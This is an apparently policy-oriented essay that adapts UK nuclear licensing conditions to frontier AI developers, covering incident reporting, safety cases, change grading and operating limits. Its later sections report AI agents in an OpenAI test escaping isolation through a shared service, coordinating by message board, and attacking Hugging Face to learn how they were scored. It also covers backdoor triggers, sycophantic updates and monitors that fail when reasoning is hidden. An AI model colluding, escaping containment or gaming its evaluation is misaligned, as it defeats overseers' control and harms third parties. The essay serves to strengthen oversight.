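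The regulator would have to choose carefully which incidents must be reported. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 involved a small breach of the rules, the company would have 100 incidents to report every day. The regulator could miss a serious one among them. The company might instead log minor breaches for inspectors to sample and report only the worst immediately.

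The condition also requires the licensee to have its investigation procedures ready before an incident. OpenAI apparently did not have them ready for the Hugging Face investigation. Three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in October 2026, two of whom had worked on the investigation, wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" while it was under way (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Some improvisation was probably unavoidable in an unprecedented incident, but a company can decide in advance who will lead an investigation, which records to preserve and what outside investigators may see.

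Condition 7 would do less for the public. At present each developer chooses how much to tell outsiders when something goes wrong, as Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Reports under the condition would go to the regulator, so the public would learn more only if the regulator published them.

Condition 11 requires the licensee to rehearse its emergency plans as often as ONR specifies, and to consult any outside body whose help the plans rely on, such as the local authority. An AI developer could rehearse cutting off a model that its own staff depend on. The exercise would show who has the authority to do this at night, how long it takes for all the model's agents to stop, and which of the company's security tools stop working because they run on the same model.

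Consulting the right outsiders would be harder. Planners around a nuclear site know roughly who lives downwind, but a rogue model could attack almost any computer on the internet. The developer could agree plans with its cloud providers and a national cybersecurity agency, which could then warn everyone else. If a thief had already copied the weights, a shutdown would not help much, so the plan would have to focus on warning possible victims.

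### Competent staff and management systems

Under condition 12, only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" may do work that could affect safety. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, says that seniority alone does not qualify staff to manage reorganisations. ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide from April 2026, adds that filling a post is not enough and that inspectors should confirm the person can realistically do the job.

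This would suit some AI jobs better than others. The security industry already knows a good deal about what makes a competent network defender, but nobody has an established way to certify that a person can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. A developer could still require people in that role to have found faults planted in practice models, much as control-room operators train on simulators.

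Developers also use models to write code and run experiments, but condition 12 applies to people. The simplest way to adapt it would be to make a named employee answerable for each risky operation, even if a model carried it out. That employee would need enough time and knowledge to check the model's work, so the company could not assign one person to supervise thousands of agents.

ONR's power to remove someone from a supervisory role would be more controversial at an AI company, because a government on bad terms with the developer could use it to get rid of a critic. An AI version should probably require written reasons and offer a quick appeal.

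Condition 17 requires management systems that "give due priority to safety", along with quality controls on anything that may affect safety. An AI company could adopt that wording without changing how it works. ONR's assessment principles are a little more demanding, since under them a licensee's decision-making should recognise and resolve conflicts between safety and commercial or schedule pressure. At an AI developer, an inspector could pick a recent launch, ask who had wanted to delay it, and check whether the records show why the company went ahead.

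### Safety cases for frontier models

Condition 14, on safety cases, needs the least rewriting, but meeting it would require the most new science. A safety case concerns one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework applies to a whole company. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives that state how safe the system must be, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that gives the conditions under which all this holds.

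Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is for the model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer makes an "inability argument", which is that the model is not capable enough to do this even if it tries. The developer lists the abilities that such a disaster would require, sets a red line for each, and presents tests showing that the model has not crossed any of them. The evidence also includes reports by outside testers, expert advice on where to put the red lines, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

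Nobody could confirm the one in ten million figure by waiting. If a system runs for T years without a disaster, we can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/T, so the developer would need 30 million years without a disaster. Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened, and they do it partly by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a certain fault occurs once in 100 years, and there are two independent safety systems, one that fails to respond once in 1,000 times and another that fails once in 100 times. The accident should then happen about once in ten million years. Engineers can estimate each number by testing the equipment.

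An AI developer might try the same with safeguards. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 100,000 gets through. But a single prompt might get past both. And if the model stopped writing down its real reasoning, the monitor would be nearly useless and about one in 100 would get through. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A safety case cannot prevent that, but it would record that the argument depended on the monitor, so a reviewer would know which conclusion to withdraw.

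Developers also lose the option of making inability arguments as their models improve. After OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to do serious damage with them. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to make either argument reliably for much more dangerous systems.

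Developers already publish some of what a safety case needs. Their test results are evidence, and Anthropic's Risk Reports compare models with the company's thresholds. But a safety case also has to justify the thresholds by explaining why a model that stays below them is safe enough to release. A regulator would most want to examine this justification, and a developer leaves it out if it shows only that it followed its own framework.

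Regulators could use safety cases without a licence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government might at first require developers to submit them, with no power to refuse a release, so that officials can practise reviewing them. A court could also use an old safety case to decide whether a developer had been negligent. A licence would also bar a company from proceeding until the regulator accepts its safety case, as in the nuclear, rail and petrochemical industries.

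There are reasonable arguments against relying on safety cases. Critics in other industries say they can create false confidence, because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Reviews are subjective, so a weak case may pass. Much of the text may also be confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator was too lenient. These problems would be worse in AI, where reviewers have less experience. Still, trying to write a safety case can be useful even if no regulator reads it, because the developer may discover that it cannot argue convincingly that its model is safe.

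Condition 15, on reviewing safety cases, is easier to adapt than nuclear practice suggests. The usual ten-year interval would be far too long for AI, but the condition doesn't require it. It lets ONR direct a review at whatever intervals it chooses. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a trigger instead of a fixed interval. Its safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training, measured against a tenth of the computing power of the original run. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

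### A safety committee that reports to the regulator

OpenAI already has several bodies that resemble a nuclear safety committee. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three of them: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In 2024 OpenAI gave the Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of its board, the authority to delay a release. A nuclear safety committee can only give advice, which the licensee may reject.

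The nuclear committee has more influence outside the company. Under condition 13, ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can veto any member and can require the licensee to refer particular subjects to the committee. At least five members must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation. That person can easily lose an argument, but ONR receives the minutes and has the power to act on what that person argued.

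A developer could adopt all of this within weeks if it could find the members. Together they would need to understand model testing, computer security and biological weapons, among other things, and at least one would have to be independent. Many of the best-qualified people work or used to work for a developer, or own shares in one. The regulator's veto over members would therefore matter more than in the nuclear industry, which has many retired engineers to choose from.

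### How ONR grades changes to an organisation

A company can become less safe without changing its equipment, for example by losing the people who understood it. Condition 36 is meant to prevent this, and it applies to the whole company, including a head office far from the reactor.

The licensee writes a "nuclear baseline", which lists the posts and skills it needs to stay safe and explains why they are enough. When a manager proposes a change, the licensee compares it with the baseline. It must then grade the change by what could happen if it were badly planned or carried out, without counting any precautions. An independent reviewer challenges the grade, and borderline changes get the higher grade.

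Licensees typically use four categories. The nuclear examples below come from ONR, and the AI examples are invented.

| Category | Possible loss of safety | Nuclear example | AI example | What ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | Sale or merger of the licensee | Giving all safety testing to a contractor | The change waits for ONR's agreement |
| 2 | Significant | Large cut to a team with a safety role | Halving the team that monitors models in internal use | At least 20 working days' notice, during which ONR can decide to review the change |
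| 3 | Minor | Small cut to a team | Moving two testers to a product team | An entry in a register that ONR can sample |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Closing a team that has finished building a billing system | An entry in the same register |

If ONR tells the licensee that it wants to review a category 2, 3 or 4 change, the licensee must wait for ONR's agreement before making it. This is a derived power, backed by ONR's legal power to halt a change until it consents. ONR expects to use the legal power rarely, because the two sides would normally negotiate an amended plan first.

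Inspectors also look for "salami slicing", in which a company divides a large change into small ones to avoid scrutiny. An AI developer that wanted to close a 30-person safety team could move three people out each month for ten months. Each move might look like a Category 3 change, although closing the team at once would be at least Category 2. An inspector can use the register to add up these moves.

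AI companies may object that they reorganise too often for this, and four weeks' notice is a long time in their industry. ONR has some experience with fast-changing organisations, since companies building new nuclear plants grow quickly and reorganise often. It accepts that they may not get the structure right first time and wants their procedures to be flexible. But it normally expects about 12 months of evidence that the procedures work before it grants a licence, and an AI regulator could hardly ask existing developers to stop work for that long. The regulator could instead license them provisionally while they built up that evidence.

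### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme.

OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking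 out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company objected to her access to an executive's email. In her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and believed senior colleagues supported this work. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

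Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed.

If OpenAI had held a licence with a version of condition 36, it would first have had to decide whether the dismissals counted as an organisational change. Replacing one person with another of similar ability normally falls under condition 12 and needs no separate assessment. But ONR expects a licensee to assess several changes in the same area together. By analogy with ONR's examples, losing three people from a large safety team would probably be Category 3, though it could be Category 2 if few others could do their work.

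Category 2 normally requires 20 working days' notice, which makes little sense for alleged misconduct, because an employer that thinks someone is mishandling secrets will want to cut off that person's access the same day. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The duty could more sensibly apply to the work that the dismissals left uncovered. OpenAI would have had to record who would now deal with METR and run the safety cases programme, and show that those people had the time and skill. The regulator could have asked to see the assessment and, if it was poor, required the company to cover the work properly. A regulator probably would not use its power to halt a reorganisation to keep an individual in a job, and condition 36 does not mention reinstatement.

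A version of condition 13 would not necessarily have sent the dismissals to the safety committee either. ONR expects a licensee to seek the committee's advice on changes of high safety significance, so a Category 3 change might never have reached it. But if the committee had discussed the researchers' letter, OpenAI would have had to send the regulator a full record within 14 days. If the committee had advised the company to protect METR's access and the company had refused, OpenAI would also have had to give the regulator its reasons. As things stood, the letter went to three bodies inside OpenAI, and the researchers had to publish it to be sure anyone else would see it.

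Conditions 7 and 17 might have helped more, by settling the rules beforehand. OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies", but the researchers say the policies for the investigation were still being written. They also ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Under a licence, those procedures would have been part of the company's arrangements for investigating incidents, and a regulator could have compared them with what Korbak did.

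Even with these duties in place, employment and whistleblower law would have determined whether the dismissals were fair. A company that wanted to punish a critic could still cite misconduct, but doing so repeatedly would be harder if an inspector could see from the register that safety staff kept leaving soon after they disagreed with management.

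## Controlling changes to models that are updated continuously

Licence conditions 20 and 22 take the same graded approach to equipment that condition 36 takes to reorganisations. Condition 22 covers changes to existing plant, and condition 20 covers changes to the design of plant under construction. AI developers change their products far more often than power station operators change their plant.

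### How a nuclear licensee controls a change

The licence defines a modification as "any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases", including repairs and replacements. ONR's *LC22*, an inspection guide from April 2026, says this includes changes to safety-related software, operators' workarounds and the deliberate defeat of an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous combination of actions. Condition 22 also covers experiments and applies to both temporary and permanent changes.

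Suppose engineers at a power station want to replace the software that starts its backup cooling pumps. They first write a proposal that defines the problem and the change. As with a reorganisation, they then grade the change by the harm it could do if it went wrong, normally assuming no other safety system would prevent that harm. If the pumps failed to start, the fuel could overheat and release radioactivity beyond the site. The change therefore belongs in Category 1, even if the new software differs from the old by only a few lines.

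ONR's examples of Category 1 changes include those that could expose somebody off the site to more than 5 millisieverts of radiation, nearly twice what a person in Britain typically receives in a year from all sources. A Category 2 change could cause a significant hazard on the site but little outside it. Category 3 covers minor hazards within a building, and Category 4 covers those confined to the immediate work area.

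Next, the engineers write a justification for the change that covers its effects on other equipment. Independent reviewers examine the more significant changes, and the most significant also go to the nuclear safety committee. Category 1 changes usually need ONR's agreement before work starts, sometimes stage by stage. ONR expects the licensee to inform it of Category 2 changes and does not normally consider Category 3 changes. It can order the licensee to halt a change in any category.

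After installing the software, the licensee must test it, update the drawings, operating instructions, training and safety case, and formally close the modification. Inspectors see a backlog of changes that are physically finished but not closed as a warning sign. The licensee also keeps a register of current and planned modifications, partly to stop teams making conflicting changes to the same system.

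Condition 20 follows similar steps but accepts less evidence at first. ONR's guide to the condition, *LC20*, allows engineers to submit a design change before working out every detail, because a plant under construction poses no nuclear risk until active commissioning. They must list the missing work and finish it before introducing any radiological hazard. The licensee must also distinguish real design changes from normal design development. An independent check should catch grades that are too high as well as too low, since over-grading diverts reviewers from more important changes.

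A model in training is a little like a plant under construction, and a developer could hardly write a full justification for every adjustment to a training run. ONR can wait for the full evidence only because a half-built reactor contains no nuclear hazard, whereas a half-trained model may already be worth stealing or able to break out of a test environment. An AI version of condition 20 should therefore require the full justification before the model could first do serious harm, which may be well before its release.

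### Grading five changes to an AI system

Condition 22's definition is broad enough to cover most of what developers do to a finished model. A new training run is closer to building new plant, which condition 19 controls, but it needs a grade for the same reasons. The grades below are illustrative and are based on ONR's method of assuming that the change goes wrong.

| Change | Apparent size | What could follow if it were badly conceived or carried out | Grade |
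|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) | A few sentences | The model turns abusive towards every user at once, or loses a safeguard that relied on the old wording | 3, or 2 if a safeguard relies on the prompt |
| Small fine-tune | A few thousand training examples | The model stops refusing dangerous requests, or picks up bad behaviour unrelated to the examples | 2, or 1 if refusals hold back a dangerous ability |
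| Access to a new tool | No change to the weights | A model that could only describe a cyberattack can now carry one out | 4 for a calculator, 1 for free use of computers connected to the internet |
| Many more copies running in parallel | No change to any single copy | Rare faults become common, copies work together, and human reviewers fall behind | 2, or 1 if the copies can act outside the company |
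| New training run | Months of work on thousands of chips | The model gains a dangerous ability that nobody predicted | 1 for the company's most capable model yet, 3 for a small model with a narrow use |

The amount of computing or code a change involves is a poor guide to its grade. Giving a model a new tool requires no training, but it can belong in the same category as a training run that costs billions of dollars. Conversely, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, point out that a developer can rewrite the code that runs a model, or move the model to different hardware, without affecting its behaviour.

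Extra copies of a model are easy to overlook because each is identical to one the developer has already tested. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident on any day. A company running 100 copies would expect an incident about every three years, and a company running 100,000 would expect one every day. This assumes that the copies act independently, which they may not, given that about 700 agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

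Changing one system can also cause problems in another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to sound an alarm afterwards. The supplier retrains the first system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system then receives estimates unlike those it was tested with, and may become worse at spotting patients whose condition is worsening. ONR's guide addresses this kind of problem by requiring the licensee to check every safety case that a change affects.

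### Small updates that changed behaviour

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version.

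A licensee could easily have put each of those changes in a low category. ONR tells inspectors to look at the combined effect of related modifications, which might have helped. An independent reviewer with the authority to delay the release might have helped more, because the testers had already noticed something wrong.

A rule that applied only to new weights would have missed two incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot changed its behaviour without retraining. In May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt by someone who had bypassed its review process, and promised stricter checks. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed outdated instructions that an update had activated for 16 hours, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

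The best experimental evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity and by giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

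In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on nearly the same code had almost no such effect, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. A developer that tested it without the trigger would probably have thought it safe.

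None of these updates caused a catastrophe, and the accounts of the ChatGPT and Grok failures come mainly from the companies responsible. Newer models may also be less sensitive to small changes. But all three cases are evidence against any rule that exempts a change because it is small.

### Where current rules draw the line

The European Union has the most explicit numerical rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model should, in principle, take on the legal duties of a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change.

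The guidelines estimate the training computation of a typical language model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that modified it would become a provider if it used more than 10^25.

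Suppose the company fine-tunes the model with 10^23 operations. That is 1% of the threshold, but it would mean training on about 33 billion tokens, roughly the text of 250,000 books. The Commission treats the same number of operations as a sign that a model trained from scratch is a general-purpose model. A fine-tune on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, similar in scale to the insecure-code experiment, would use about 9 × 10^18 operations, or around a millionth of the threshold.

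An ordinary fine-tune doesn't change P, so P cancels out when we compare the fine-tune with the original training. The rule therefore depends on whether the company used a third as much training data as the original developer. It ignores the content of the data, which accounted for the difference in the control experiment.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model needed, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations on the model in this example would therefore become a provider only if it did not know the original figure. The guidelines do not specify whether to add together several fine-tunes that each fall below the threshold.

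The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without much paperwork. This aim is sensible because most companies that fine-tune a model are small and would struggle to assess catastrophic risks. But as a result, the rule mainly decides who has to file documents. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could still look at the effect of a particular change.

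Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third rule never applies to the original developer. Anything a developer does to its own model after the main pretraining run starts counts as part of the same model's life, however large the change. But a developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, it must also update its report to the AI Office before releasing a change that materially undermines its earlier case for the model's safety.

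For AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, the AI Act has a test much closer to condition 22. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, wants official guidance to list the kinds of change that could qualify, including new prompts, tools, filters and arrangements for human oversight.

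These duties will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Systems already in service by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. That gives operators a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system safer.

The exemption for planned changes would be hard to apply to frontier models, although it would save a great deal of work by letting a developer describe a year of routine updates in advance and have them assessed all at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will find one soon. A general-purpose model also has no single intended purpose to compare the change with.

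European law is also unclear about trials on real users. Developers often give an updated model to a random share of users to see how they respond. Schnurr notes that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and that it offers no separate route for testing general-purpose models in those conditions. Condition 22 avoids this problem because it applies the same controls to experiments and modifications.

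California's SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets developers decide which changes are substantial. A developer's safety framework has to explain how it makes that decision. This fits the approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and officials check what they say about them. New York and Illinois appear to leave the threshold similarly open. A British nuclear licensee also writes its own scheme for grading changes, but ONR can reject it.

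Developers' own frameworks have used several triggers for reassessing a model. Anthropic's October 2024 framework called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, which would catch small changes that add up. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is based more directly on the effects of a change. It covers significant changes to how the company deploys a model, such as major new features, if its earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. It also covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, though the company has to test an update to discover such a gain. Both frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, so neither would necessarily have stopped the flattering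 version of GPT-4o.

### Whether frequent updates would swamp the regulator

A regulator that had to approve every update would soon have a long queue. Suppose a developer makes 2,000 changes a year that might affect safety, and each takes an official 30 working days to assess. The regulator would need over 270 officials, each working 220 days a year, for that one company. Safety fixes would wait in the same queue as new features, so users might live for months with a flaw the developer already knew how to repair.

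Nuclear licensees avoid this by handling most changes themselves. Suppose the developer grades 20 of its changes as Category 1 and 100 as Category 2. If officials spend 30 days on each Category 1 change, two days on each Category 2 change, and one day on each of a sample of 50 lesser changes, they need 850 days, or about four people working full time. These figures are invented, but the approach saves officials' time wherever most changes are minor.

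The regulator then depends heavily on the developer's grading. A company in a hurry could call a major change minor or split it into several minor ones, so inspectors would have to check its register of modifications, as nuclear inspectors do for reorganisations. ONR also expects each licensee to have a "design authority", a group that understands the plant well enough to judge proposed changes. An AI developer could have a similar group approve changes from every product team. Its members would understand their system less well than reactor engineers understand a reactor, because nobody can yet trace most of a large model's behaviour to particular weights.

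That gap in understanding is the more serious difficulty for AI. An engineer can usually say which equipment a new pump could affect. But if any fine-tune might change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, a cautious developer would have to put nearly every fine-tune of a dangerous model in Category 1, and the queue would return.

ONR's guide lets operators of some existing plants take limited credit for safety systems when they grade a change, provided that those systems are proven and the change clearly does not affect them. An AI developer might similarly get a lower grade for a fine-tune if a separate filter checked the model's outputs, the update went to 1% of users first, and staff could restore the old version within minutes. The developer would have to show that the filter worked and that the fine-tune had not taught the model to get around it. A company that publishes its model's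 weights could not take credit for restoring the old version, because it cannot recall the new one.

The developer could also adjust the grade after measuring what the change had done. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the old and new models' abilities across many kinds of task, or comparing their answers question by question. The second method can reveal changes that average scores hide. If both models get 900 out of 1,000 questions right but fail on entirely different ones, their scores are identical even though they differ on 200 questions. A licence could require such a comparison for every fine-tune, and require the developer to move the change up a category if the difference exceeded a set amount. Most of the comparison could run automatically overnight. It would still miss behaviour that appears only in response to an unknown trigger, so the most dangerous models would need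 other safeguards.

Urgent repairs need a faster route. ONR's guide allows for emergency modifications with rapid review, as long as the licensee labels temporary changes, sets time limits for them and removes them when they expire. OpenAI made an urgent repair in April 2025, when it edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery until it could restore the old version. Under a nuclear-style licence, it could have made the same edit that night if it had already set out in its arrangements who could approve the edit and how soon someone independent had to check it.

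## Setting operating limits for AI systems

Even if a licensee controls every change to its plant, operators could run it too hot or with the alarms switched off. Four licence conditions deal with this. Condition 23 requires the licensee to work out limits for safe operation, and condition 24 requires written instructions for staying within them. Condition 27 forbids operation without working safety equipment, which condition 28 requires the licensee to maintain and test.

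An AI developer could write similar limits today, but it would find it much harder to show that a particular limit was safe, because most of the evidence would come from tests of how its models behave.

### From the safety case to the control room

Licence condition 23 requires the safety case for any operation that may affect safety to identify the "conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". The licence calls these operating rules. A limit is a value that the plant must not exceed, such as a temperature. A condition is a required state of the plant, such as having enough working pumps or enough staff on shift. *Control of Operations in the Nuclear Industry* (Trimble, 2004) compared the limits to a fence set back from a slope. Analysts are highly confident that the plant is safe inside the fence. It may also be safe just outside, but nobody has shown that, so a licensee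 must do more research before moving the fence closer to the slope.

Only some hazards need an operating rule. Trimble, then a government nuclear inspector, wrote that inspectors usually expected a rule for any fault that could occur more often than about once in 1,000 years and expose people to more radiation than the law allows.

ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* advises inspectors to be suspicious of rules that managers have introduced without support from the safety case, and to challenge any that serve commercial targets. The licensee must comply with its rules "at all times", although ONR accepts a check once per shift for some of them. In 2016 ONR stopped requiring its approval for individual rules at the operating reactors. It now approves the overall framework and concentrates on changes to the most important rules.

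Condition 24 requires licensees to turn the rules into instructions for staff. For example, a rule might allow only one container of plutonium in a glovebox at a time, and the instructions would set out how to move containers in and out.

Condition 27 bars the licensee from operating plant unless the plant has enough suitable safety equipment, correctly connected and working. The safety case can allow some flexibility. ONR gives the example of a reactor that normally needs four emergency feed pumps. The rules might let it run with three for 24 hours during maintenance, perhaps at reduced power, and with two for a shorter time, before requiring a controlled shutdown.

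Under condition 28, staff must test the pumps often enough to notice when one has failed. If a device fails unnoticed f times a year on average, and staff test it every T years, it will be broken for a fraction of about fT/2 of the time, because the average failure happens halfway between two tests. A device that fails once a year would be broken about 4% of the time with monthly tests, but about 0.1% with daily ones.

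### A limit on coolant temperature

In a pressurised water reactor, water cools fuel rods encased in metal cladding. If the rods give off heat too fast, a layer of steam forms on the cladding. Steam removes heat much less effectively than water, so the cladding can quickly overheat and fail, releasing radioactive material into the coolant. Engineers call the heat flow at which this happens the critical heat flux, and they have measured it for decades on electrically heated rods in test rigs.

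Operators can't measure the heat flow at the surface of every fuel rod, so ONR prefers rules based on temperatures and pressures that operators can read from instruments. It expects the safety case to show how those readings relate to the hazard.

Suppose the safety case shows that, at a given power and pressure, the cladding is safe as long as the coolant leaves the core at no more than 340°C. This is the safety limit, L. The automatic shutdown has to start at a lower temperature, because the thermometer may be wrong by some amount e, and because the temperature will keep rising at a rate r during the time t that the shutdown takes to work. The setting S must therefore satisfy

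S ≤ L − e − r × t.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow ONR's guidance. A reactor's coolant must not exceed 340°C. If the thermometer could read 2 degrees too low, and the worst foreseeable fault would heat the coolant by 1 degree a second for 4 seconds, the reactor must be set to shut down at no higher than 334°C. The licensee might choose 332°C in case its analysis is slightly wrong. It might then forbid operators to exceed 328°C, so that ordinary fluctuations do not trigger a shutdown, and normally run the reactor at 325°C.

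Each degree of margin costs money because hotter coolant generates electricity more efficiently. Trimble noted that reactors therefore tend to run with small margins, while the operator of a tank of hot radioactive waste gains nothing by letting it get close to boiling. AI developers are more like reactor operators, since a model is usually more useful with more tools, more copies and fewer interruptions.

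### The boundary that failed at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The company had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. It was running the agents on isolated machines and assumed they could not reach the internet or communicate with each other.

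Both assumptions depended on a shared internal service that supplied software to the test machines. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), this service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. The agents used it as a message board and found a way through it to the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, and together did things none could have done alone. The roughly 700 that joined the attack seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that hundreds of agents were using one agent's way into Hugging Face within hours.

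The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the account of earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the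 company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, while the leaders of the response still did not understand the significance of the message board. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and began their main attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

A version of condition 23 would have required OpenAI to produce a safety case for the test before running it. Keeping the agents isolated would have been an operating rule, and OpenAI would have had to explain in the safety case what enforced it. A reviewer might then have asked whether the shared service could keep agents apart.

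The company would also have had to check that the agents were following the rule, and to act if they were not. ONR expects operators to bring a plant to a safer state without delay if they do not understand what it is doing or cannot show that it is within its limits. They may return it to service only after showing that this is safe. By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June at the latest, two weeks before the main attack, and kept it stopped until someone understood the message board. Condition 24 would have required this step to be in the on-call staff's written instructions, so they would not have had to decide whether the alarm was serious enough to stop the test.

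A version of condition 27 would have barred OpenAI from running the tests without a working monitor. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The need to measure the models' full abilities does not explain why the monitors were not running, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning does not stop the agent from showing what it can do.

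Condition 28 might have helped less. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated machines and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. More frequent tests might have found those flaws, but a developer can't count on finding every flaw before a very capable model does.

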